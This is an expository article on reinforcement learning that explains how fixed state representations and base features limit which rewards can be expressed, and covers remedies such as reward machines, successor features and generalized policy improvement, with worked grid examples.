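# Fixed state features in reinforcement learning, and learning the features that rewards and values depend on

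## States, features, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a board game or a robot's surroundings, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. Researchers have used it to train chess and Go programs, teach robots to handle objects, and improve the mathematical reasoning of large language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same theory to describe how animals and people learn.

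Before learning starts, a designer usually describes the environment as a set of states or a list of features, then specifies how much reward each state or feature brings. This is convenient while the goal stays the same, but it can become a constraint when goals change, because a reward can only depend on what the description records. Several lines of research therefore try to have the agent learn its features from how the environment behaves, from reward, from people or from the goal itself.

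### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r that assigns a number to each state, action or transition. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

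One of Sutton and Barto's examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, "high" and "low", which describe its battery charge. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The state leaves out the floor plan and the locations of the cans. The example is deliberately small, but every MDP depends on a similar choice about what to record.

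A state is different from an observation, which is what the agent receives from its environment at one time step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the MDP as the simplified case in which the observation reveals the whole state. Often it doesn't. For example, an image of a door could come from many locations, each of which may require a different action. This is called aliasing, which means giving the same description to situations that differ in a way that matters. The theory rules out aliasing by requiring states to be Markov, meaning that a state includes everything about the past that bears on future states and rewards. Sutton and Barto call this a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state", so whoever builds the state has to include enough information to satisfy it.

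A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stretch of future rewards, and the usual choice is their discounted sum, the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a reason to reach the reward sooner. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

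The value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows a given policy:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Since the return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return after that, values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

Most learning algorithms use it in some form, often through the action-value function Qπ(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following π.

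A state's value can be higher or lower than the immediate reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves at random and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving one special cell gives a reward of 10, but the cell's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands at the edge of the grid, where random steps often hit the boundary and give a reward of −1. The landing cell has a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) is about 8.8. Leaving a second special cell gives a reward of 5, but that cell's value is 5.3 because the agent lands in a cell with a positive value. Reward and value are both functions of the state, so two situations represented by the same state have the same value, however much they actually differ.

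### Goals as rewards

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent such an ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected-utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences scale when an extra step is added at the start. The first axiom requires every pair of options to be comparable, so it excludes the preferences of a person who finds justice and mercy incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses this restriction.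 Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that if a task is defined as, for instance, a set of acceptable policies, there are tasks that no reward function of the usual kind captures.

Murphy notes that a reward function usually depends on the current state and action, or on the latest transition. A user has to write this function, so even where the reward hypothesis holds, the agent receives its goal through someone's description of states.

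### Features, and a grid of coloured objects

A feature is a number that one can compute from a state or transition, such as "the object is red" (1 or 0) or "distance to the door". Features let a designer state a reward without listing every state. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward of a transition as a weighted sum:

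r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

Here φ is a vector of base features, and w is a vector of task weights that set how much each base feature counts in the current task. For example, as an animal gets hungry or thirsty, the features for food and water stay the same, but the weights on them change.

As Barreto and colleagues point out, the equation alone doesn't restrict which reward functions can be represented, because the reward itself could be one of the features, with a weight of 1. Once φ is fixed, each choice of w defines one task, and the only reward functions available are linear combinations of the base features.

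Take a small example. A grid of five by five cells holds four objects: one red and round, one red and square, one blue and round, one blue and square. The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and collects an object by stepping onto its cell, after which the object is gone. The goal says which objects to collect. If the objects always start in the same places, a Markov state needs the agent's position and a record of which objects remain, so there are at most 25 × 16 = 400 states. Let φ have four entries (red, blue, round, square), each equal to 1 when the current step collects an object with that property and 0 otherwise. Collecting the red square gives φ = (1, 0, 0, 1). Three goals then look like this:

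| Goal | w | Red round | Red square | Blue round | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red objects | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect round objects | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Collect red objects, but squares count against | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the agent picks up the red round object on its second step and the red square one on its fifth, with γ = 0.9. If the goal is to collect red objects, the return is 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56. If the goal is to collect round ones, the return for the same walk is 0.9. Only the weights on the features differ between the two cases, and successor features, the expected discounted sums of the base features under a policy, make use of this.

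Such grids are common in research on changing goals. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, used a ten-by-ten grid with ten objects, each either "coffee" or "food". Their agent earned reward only by picking up objects, and different weights on the two types defined different tasks, such as seeking coffee while avoiding food.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

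People who object to fixed features in reinforcement learning may have any of three things in mind, and the remedies are different.

They may mean the state space on which the reward is defined. Suppose the designer of the grid records each object's colour and leaves out its shape. The red round object and the red square one are now interchangeable, and no reward over these states can pay for one without paying for the other. New weights do not help, and neither does a better learning algorithm. Somebody has to redraw the states. (The designer's states can also be richer than the agent's. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who may know every detail of the environment, while the agent, Bob, has to learn through interaction alone and with a restricted class of models.)

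Or they may mean the base features. If the states record shape but φ counts only red and blue objects, a reward for round objects is a function of the state but lies outside the linear span of φ. Adding a feature for roundness fixes this without changing the states.

The last possibility is the set of features the agent uses to approximate values. A table with one entry per state is enough for 400 states, but chess has far too many positions for a table, so an agent must estimate values with a formula. This could be a weighted sum of features or a neural network whose last layer computes such a sum from the outputs of earlier layers. Call the inputs to the sum value features. They need not resemble base features. In the grid, distance to the nearest red object helps predict value, though no goal there rewards distance. If the value features don't include shape but the reward depends on it,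 the goal is still correctly stated, but the agent predicts badly. It also gets evidence of the mistake, because the rewards it receives differ from its predictions. If a designer instead leaves shape out of the states or the base features, and computes the reward from those, the agent gets no such evidence, because the reward doesn't depend on shape either and its predictions can all be correct.

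Deep reinforcement learning uses many-layered neural networks to learn the value features. Konidaris (2019) thinks this explains at least part of its success. In the account given in *On the necessity of abstraction*, the layers turn the input into a new representation suited to the task, and the policy depends only on the last layer. In the most impressive case that Konidaris cites, a single network architecture and learning algorithm mastered a large number of Atari video games from raw pixels rather than hand-picked features. But the network starts from a state that somebody has already specified. With video input, as Murphy explains, the simplest practice is to define the state as the last few frames, stacked together. Recurrent networks replace this state with a running summary of past observations, but they usually learn the summary to maximize a reward that someone else has written.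 The complaint about fixed features is therefore out of date for value features, but still mostly accurate for the states on which designers define reward.

### Chess, a busy road and a taxi

In chess, the designer supplies both the description of the board and the reward. Sutton and Barto give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They advise against rewarding captured pieces, because the agent might find a way to take pieces but still lose the game. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, took roughly four hours to learn chess and used no specialist chess knowledge. Konidaris argues that the remaining human knowledge is in how the problem is formulated. The network receives an eight-by-eight array in which each square is empty or holds one of six piece types in one of two colours,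 and the available actions are the legal moves.

The array alone would not be Markov, because a picture of the board cannot show whether the king has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal. The inputs listed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) therefore include castling rights, the number of times the position has occurred, and the number of moves without progress, since repetition and lack of progress can both end a game in a draw. The AlphaZero team also reported that training worked robustly with many reasonable encodings. In chess, then, including the right facts matters more than how the designer arranges them, but those facts are specific to the game. Designers hand-crafted the network's input and output layers separately for each game, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and a network trained on shogi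 does not play Go well.

A robot with a camera and motors would not be given such an array. Konidaris shows three chessboards that look very different but have their pieces in the same position. To play chess, the robot would have to construct a description like AlphaZero's for itself, and then others to schedule a flight or juggle.

Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, write that reinforcement learning assumes that reward and value functions depend on a state representation that is "predefined and fixed". Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace this to an asymmetry in the formalism, where states are defined without reference to reward but the reward function takes the state as its input. They accept that this may be useful for well-defined tasks, but they doubt that people and animals typically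 have any true set of states to start from, because which distinctions matter depends on the current goal. Someone trying to cross a busy road should represent where the crossing is and what the pedestrian signal shows, while someone trying to hail a taxi needs to know what types of vehicle are coming and whether they are free to take passengers. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon propose starting with the goal and deriving the states from it. They call these telic states, each of which is a class of distributions over experience that are equally good for a given goal.

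The charge is fair as a description of the textbook theory. Sutton and Barto call the choice of representation "more art than science" and concentrate on how to learn once someone has chosen one. Amir and colleagues recognize that designers often use deep networks to find a state representation for messier tasks, such as a robot's motion in unfamiliar surroundings, but they object that the designers still treat the result as an approximation to some true underlying state space.

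The road example could also be modelled with a single fixed set of states, each including the crossing, the signal and the availability of every taxi. The two goals would then be two reward functions over the same states. Konidaris models a general-purpose agent in much this way, with a single MDP over everything its sensors deliver and a reward that varies with the task. But he also holds that many tasks are feasible only in a smaller, task-specific description, which the agent must build on top of the large one. With the single set of states, the pedestrian would have to learn to achieve each goal in a state space with many details relevant only to the other.

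## Goals that a fixed set of features cannot express

In the coloured grid, the rewards for collecting red objects and for collecting round ones differ only in the weights on the features. No choice of weights gives exactly the reward for "collect the red round object", because a weighted sum adds the same amount for red whether or not the object is also round. The features also cannot express goals whose reward depends on something they leave out or on what happened earlier.

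### Rewards outside the linear span

When an agent with fixed base features receives a reward function that isn't a weighted sum of them, the usual approach is to look for the weights that come closest. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the standard formula, a least-squares projection:

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

Here E[φr] lists the average of each feature times the reward, and E[φφᵀ] is a table of the average product of every pair of features, both taken over a data set of transitions. Multiplying by the table's inverse corrects for overlap, so that two features that usually occur together don't both get full credit for the same reward. Since the table doesn't involve the reward, the agent can compute it before it knows the goal, and then needs only some samples of the reward. This suits zero-shot reinforcement learning, Ollivier's subject, in which an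 agent trains without rewards and must produce a good policy for a new reward at once, with no further learning.

In the grid, red and blue add up to 1 whenever the agent collects an object, and so do round and square. The four features therefore hold only three independent pieces of information, and the table has no inverse. The features φ = (1, red, round), where the first entry is 1 for every object collected, avoid this and allow exactly the same rewards. If the four kinds of object are equally common among those collected, the table is:

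| | 1 | Red | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Round | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For the goal "red and round", only one kind in four brings a reward, so E[φr] = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the formula gives w = (−0.25, 0.5, 0.5). Here is that goal beside two others, with the intended reward first and the fitted reward second:

| Goal | w | Red round | Red square | Blue round | Blue square |
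|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 1, 0) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Red and round | (−0.25, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 / 0.75 | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / −0.25 |
| Red and round, or blue and square | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 |

The features express "red" exactly. For "red and round", three red squares are worth as much as one red round object, ignoring discounting, so an agent in a larger grid might spend its time collecting red squares. In the last row, every object is worth 0.5, so the agent would collect whatever is nearest, whether or not it fits the goal.

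A weighted sum of the features red, blue, round and square cannot express the goal "red and round" or the goal "red and round, or blue and square". Compare a red round object and a blue square one with a red square object and a blue round one. Each feature appears once in each pair, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total reward. The first goal would require totals of 1 and 0, and the second would require 2 and 0.

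Least squares fits the reward values, but a designer usually cares about the agent's behaviour. The weights w = (−1.5, 1, 1) give 0.5 for the red round object, −0.5 for objects with one of the two properties and −1.5 for the blue square. These values are further from the intended reward than the least-squares fit, but an agent that can walk around unwanted objects would collect exactly the right one. No weights achieve this for "red and round, or blue and square". The two wanted objects would both need positive rewards and the two unwanted ones negative rewards, but these features force both pairs to have the same total.

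The fit also depends on how common each kind of object is in the data. If red round objects make up only a tenth of the data and the other three kinds are equally common, the formula gives 0.5 for a red round object instead of 0.75, because errors on rare objects add little to the average.

One remedy is to add a fourth feature, equal to 1 only for objects that are both red and round. Each of the four kinds of object can then have any reward. But k yes-or-no properties have 2ᵏ combinations, so ten properties would need 1,024 features to cover every case. In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) instead have the agent learn, for each policy, the discounted probability of meeting each combination of feature values. Successor features record only the expected discounted sum of each feature, which is the same for a red round object plus a blue square one as for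 a red square plus a blue round one, if the timing is the same. Because the probabilities distinguish these cases, the agent can evaluate its policies under any reward that is a function of the features, linear or not, although it has to learn a whole distribution to do so.

Ollivier mentions another way around this limit, which is to make later features depend on the values of earlier ones, so that the task description is no longer linear. Learning base features from the environment's dynamics is meant to give a more useful span, but some rewards will lie outside it as long as there are fewer features than distinct transitions.

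### Rewards that depend on something left out

Products of features don't help if the relevant property is missing, because aliasing then affects the reward too. If the grid's description leaves out shape and the goal is to collect round objects, the best single reward for the two red objects is the average of their true rewards, 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for each. The same is true of the blue objects.

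How much harm can such an error do? Suppose the reward is wrong by at most ε on any step. For any fixed policy, the value is then wrong by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.1 if γ = 0.9, 1 if γ = 0.99 and 10 if γ = 0.999. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), so the error is never more than 1% of the possible range. But an agent's choices often depend on much smaller differences. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, arriving two steps sooner was worth only about 0.02, which is about a fiftieth of the possible error of 1.

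An agent that chooses its policy by the wrong reward can lose up to twice the bound, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. For example, suppose an agent must spend all its time in one of two rooms, whose true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step. If its features don't distinguish the rooms and it models the reward as 0.50 in both, it may well pick the worse one. The error in each room is ε = 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the agent loses 0.02 × 100 = 2, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

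Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) proved a bound on the loss when an agent reuses old policies on a reward outside the span of its features (*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*). The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of three quantities: the largest gap between the true reward and the expressible reward that stands in for it, the gap between that stand-in and the nearest task the agent has already solved, and the error in the agent's value estimates. They conclude that performance should decline gradually as the true reward moves away from the span.

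This guarantee is useful when the gap is tiny, but in the coloured grid it is too loose to be useful. For "red and round" the gap is 0.25, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 5, even if the other two quantities are zero. There is only one red round object, so an agent that never collects it loses at most 1. The bound is higher because it allows for an error on every step, although the agent can collect only four objects. In *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) similarly call bounds on approximate value functions extremely loose in most practical settings, since the error is typically unknown and γ is close to 1.

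The bound also covers only the reward. If shape is missing from the agent's own state, the agent cannot act on it either. Suppose the designer can tell the shapes apart and rewards round objects correctly, but the agent receives only colours and the objects swap places at the start of every episode. The agent can learn that a red object is worth 0.5 on average, but it cannot choose to head for the round one. Memory would help a little, because if the first red object brings a reward of 1, the agent can infer that it was the round one and that the other isn't worth a detour.

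Aliasing of this kind is common. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone listed 20 applications of reinforcement learning from the two decades before 2011 and classed 11 as partially observable, including helicopter control, elevator dispatching and the treatment of epilepsy. They give the example of robot soccer, where a player cannot see anything outside its limited field of view, and even a complete snapshot would not show how fast the ball is moving. Designers work hard to fill such gaps by manually combining past observations, then usually treat the result as Markov even when it isn't. The survey covered what agents can sense. Omissions from a designer's reward are harder to count, because the training data may not reveal them.

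### Goals that depend on history

In the examples so far, the value of collecting an object depended only on the object. Many goals depend on what the agent did before. "Always move in the same direction, whichever it is" is an example from Abel and colleagues, who asked which tasks Alice, their designer, can convey to Bob, the agent, with a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest state, action and next state. They define a task in three ways:

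- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give every acceptable policy the highest possible value from the start state, and every other policy a lower one. In a looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats all the unacceptable ones.
- A partial ordering of policies, which their values from the start state must match.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which their discounted returns must match. This allows for tasks such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty".

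Their proof that some tasks are out of reach covers all three definitions. The main counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. In the simplest version, the agent acts once in the left state and then once in the right. Write V₁₂ for the value of choosing a₁ on the left and a₂ on the right, and so on. Then

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = r(left, a₁) + γr(right, a₂) + r(left, a₂) + γr(right, a₁) = V₁₁ + V₂₂

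If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand one. But the two sums are equal whatever the rewards are, so rewards cannot express the task. Weighted features could not express "red and round, or blue and square" for the same reason. Rewards add up over time just as weighted features add up within a step, and neither sum can represent a condition about how two things combine. Abel and colleagues also show that choosing a different γ or different transition probabilities doesn't make the task expressible.

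To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no fitting reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may be specific to the small environments they chose. A linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, find it. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will be in.

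One counterexample is less troubling than some others because its acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by defining goals over histories, so policies that produce the same histories are equally good.

Their theorem also shows exactly where history causes trouble. The four classical axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) are enough to give every history a utility u. One can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. This handles any goal that satisfies the four axioms, however much it depends on the past, but computing such a reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. To get a Markov reward one needs the fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Together with the other four, it means that utilities have the form

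u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with an extra step t at the front. The extra step adds the same amount to every utility and multiplies the differences between them by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1. It can shrink a preference or erase it, but never reverse it. The two-action task requires a reversal, since a₂ should be better on the right after a₁ on the left, and worse after a₂.

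A goal can also violate the other axioms, and then the problem is not a lack of memory. Suppose a taxi company wants the shortest average trip, provided that average energy use stays within 10 units. It prefers a 20-minute trip that uses 10 units to a 10-minute trip that uses 12, because the faster one exceeds the limit. Now suppose half of all trips are of a third kind, which takes 20 minutes and uses 8 units. If the other half are fast trips, the average is 15 minutes and exactly 10 units. If they are slow trips, the average is 20 minutes, so the company now prefers the fast ones. The independence axiom forbids this reversal. It requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

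Continuity requires a break-even point between any good and bad outcomes, so it rules out the preferences of someone who wouldn't accept any risk of injury, however small, for a faster trip. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which such preferences need a reward with two components, where the second matters only when the first is tied. They also show that the best policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties of those for ordinary rewards, unlike the best policies for constrained problems.

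A reward with several dimensions can also express tasks that a single-number reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it. In the two-action task, for example, one total could count uses of a₁ and another uses of a₂, and a policy would be acceptable if neither total is zero. But the paper gives no algorithm for checking its conditions, and an agent that maximises a single sum could not use such a reward directly.

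Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare eleven ways of specifying goals and class eight of them, including constraints, temporal logic and small programs that produce rewards, as more expressive than Markov rewards. They say Markov rewards are appealing partly because methods based on the Bellman equation handle them efficiently.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

The standard reply to the history problem is that the state was incomplete. If the state records the direction of the agent's first move, a reward of 1 for every later move in that direction expresses "always move in the same direction". This record has five possible values (four directions and "not moved yet"), so the 25 cells of the grid become at most 125 states. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later resolved the two-action counterexample with a similar construction.

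Memory can also help an agent with some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and is penalized for the variance of the total. If the odds are even, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward, which requires remembering it, gives a total of 1 every time. This is better once the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance.

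Reward machines are a systematic way to add such memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. The current memory state determines which reward function applies. In the paper's example, a robot delivering coffee to an office needs two memory states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and gets a reward for reaching the office only in the second. The reward is Markov over pairs of a location and a memory state, though not over locations alone, so ordinary learning algorithms work on the pairs.

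If the robot must bring both coffee and mail, in any order, it needs four memory states: neither, coffee only, mail only, and both. In general, remembering which of n places the agent has visited takes 2ⁿ memory states. If it must visit the places in a fixed order, a counter of completed stages is enough, with n + 1 values. In a grid of 25 cells, the numbers are:

| Places | Memory states, any order | Memory states, fixed order | Total states, any order | Total states, fixed order |
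|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 400 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 25,600 | 275 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 26,214,400 | 525 |

Four places give 400 states, the same number as in the grid with four objects. In that grid, the environment's state already showed which objects had been collected, because collected objects disappeared.

No encoding could use fewer memory states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory for a large class of history-dependent preferences over a finite number of steps. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after every common next step. By this test, "first A, then B" and "first B, then A" can be merged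 when order doesn't matter. But if only one of two histories includes a certain place, a route through all the other places completes the task after that history but not after the other, so the two must stay separate. If the preferences have no structure, the memory has to grow with the length of the history.

Learning can be easier in practice than the size of the table implies. A neural network can take twenty yes-or-no flags as input instead of using a table with a million rows, although it must then generalise correctly to combinations that were rare or absent in training. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the agent's knowledge of the machine's rules. After each real step, their algorithm works out what the same movement would have led to in every other memory state, and learns from all of these cases. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee therefore also learns how to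 get there once it has some. The method still converges to the best policy when used with a simple table-based learning algorithm, but the number of cases per step grows with the number of memory states.

A reward machine can distinguish only histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart, so it cannot express goals that require an unlimited count of visits to a place. Other kinds of memory can be more efficient for particular goals. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a running quantity called a stock to the state and can handle goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Ordinary reward machines also cannot represent noisy rewards, because they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to do so.

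A reward machine still depends on a fixed vocabulary, because someone has to specify the events that move it from one memory state to the next. The office robot comes with detectors for coffee, mail and the office. Without a detector for round objects, its reward machine cannot express a goal about them, however much memory it has. The right memory also depends on the goal. The any-order task needs the set of places visited, the fixed-order task needs only the stage, and "always move in the same direction" needs neither. A designer who must choose the states before knowing the goal can either keep the whole history, which grows with every step, or guess which parts of it will matter. Telic states are meant to make that guess unnecessary.

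## Successor features and transfer between rewards

Fixed base features rule out some goals, but they make it much easier to switch between the rest. If every reward is a weighted sum φ·w of the features, an agent can learn a policy's successor features, which record how much of each feature the policy will bring. The agent can then work out how good that policy is for any new weights without trying it again.

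### Separating the value into features and weights

The derivation takes two steps. Replace each reward in the action-value function with φ·w, then move w outside the expectation, since it is the same at every time step:

Qπ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁·w + γφₜ₊₂·w + γ²φₜ₊₃·w + …]

= E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + …]·w

= ψπ(s, a)·w

The vector ψπ(s, a) holds the successor features, one for each base feature. They depend on the policy and on how the environment behaves, but not on the reward. They also obey a Bellman equation:

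ψπ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γψπ(Sₜ₊₁, π(Sₜ₊₁)) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

This is the usual equation for action values with φ in place of the reward, so any algorithm that learns values can learn ψ, one feature at a time. Barreto and colleagues developed the idea from Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts discounted future visits to each state.

Suppose that in the coloured grid the agent starts in column 1, row 1, or (1, 1) for short. The red round object is at (1, 3), the red square at (2, 5), the blue round at (5, 1) and the blue square at (5, 3). The agent has learned one policy for collecting red objects and another for collecting blue ones. With γ = 0.9, their successor features at the start, for the best first action, are:

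| Policy | Red | Blue | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red | 1.56 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Collect blue | 0 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

We can check the Bellman equation by taking one step of the red policy. The red round object is then one step away, and the successor features are (1.73, 0, 1, 0.73). The agent collected nothing on that step, so the successor features at the start are 0.9 times these.

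Now the goal changes to "collect round objects", with w = (0, 0, 1, 0). The red policy is worth 0.90 for this goal and the blue one 0.73. If every object is worth 1, so that w = (1, 1, 0, 0), the two policies are worth 1.56 and 1.32. An agent that doesn't know the new weights has to estimate them from observed rewards, but that is an ordinary regression problem and much easier than learning a value function.

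### Generalized policy improvement

The agent could now pick whichever old policy has the highest value and follow it to the end. Generalized policy improvement, or GPI, lets it choose again at every step. In each state, the agent computes ψ·w for every stored policy and every action, finds the largest of these numbers, and takes the action that goes with it:

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψπᵢ(s, a)·w

Suppose every object is worth 1. At the start the red policy has the higher value, so the agent walks to the red round object. Only one red object is then left, three steps away, so the red policy has a value of 0.81. The blue policy has a value of 1.32 because two blue objects remain. The agent switches to the blue policy, picks up the blue square on step 6 and the blue round object on step 8, and goes back for the red square, which it reaches on step 15. Its return is 2.20, well above what either old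 policy would have earned.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the GPI policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. The agent compares the expected returns from taking each action now and following one stored policy afterwards. At the next step it can choose again, and since it can still follow that same policy, choosing again cannot lower its expected return. If the value estimates are wrong by up to ε, the GPI policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy.

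The GPI policy is not always the best one. In the example, collecting both red objects first and then both blue ones would give 2.26. The agent misses this route because the value of the red policy leaves out the blue objects the agent could collect afterwards.

### How much the agent can lose

For rewards inside the linear span, the transfer bound given earlier no longer needs a term for the part of the reward that the features cannot express. For a new task with weights w, Barreto and colleagues proved:

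Q\*(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φmax is the largest norm of the feature vector, and minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to those of the nearest task the agent has already solved. If the values are exact, only the main term remains, 2φmax minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖/(1 − γ).

The four-room experiment described below had three classes of objects, with γ = 0.95 and φmax = 1. Suppose the nearest solved task differs from the new one by 0.1 in the reward for each class. The distance between the two tasks is then √0.03, or about 0.17, and the bound is 2 × √0.03/0.05, or about 6.9. If the rewards differ by only 0.01, the bound is about 0.69.

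The bound of 6.9 is loose, for the same reason as in the coloured grid. An episode had at most twelve objects and a goal, each worth no more than 1, so no return could exceed 13 even without discounting. A change of 0.1 per object changes any policy's return by at most 1.2, so the old policy can lose at most 2.4.

The distance from a new task to the nearest solved task shrinks slowly as the agent solves more tasks. After 250 tasks drawn at random from the range used in the experiment, it is typically a little under 0.2. Halving it takes about eight times as many tasks with three weights, and about a thousand times as many with ten. An agent can still use the distance to manage memory, by storing a new ψ only when the task is far enough from those it has already solved.

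### Four rooms and a robot arm

In the main experiment, the agent moved through four connected rooms, picking up objects on its way to a goal in the farthest one. The goal was always worth 1. Every 20,000 transitions, Barreto and colleagues redrew the reward for each class of object at random between −1 and 1, so the agent had to seek some classes and avoid others. They repeated this for 250 tasks and told the agent whenever the task changed.

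The experiments compared successor features and GPI with two other methods. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, started afresh on each task. Probabilistic policy reuse kept all its old policies and sometimes followed one of them, favouring those that had earned more on the current task. Policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and successor features earned more than twice that of policy reuse.

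One version of the agent received exact base features: an indicator for each class of object and one for the goal. Another learned its base features from data that Q-learning collected during the first 20 tasks. Barreto and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks, with a separate output for each. The shared hidden layer served as φ, and each task's output weights served as its w.

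The agent with learned features reached good performance sooner than the one with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learned features are active over most of the environment and so act like a dense reward. An exact feature is zero except when the agent picks up an object or reaches the goal, so the agent learns little about ψ from most steps. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

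This result is encouraging for learning base features, but the setup made the learning easier. Although the network had to find a useful set of base features, its input already recorded the agent's position and which objects it had picked up, and the exact features could be computed from this record. The 20 training tasks also came from the same distribution as the later ones.

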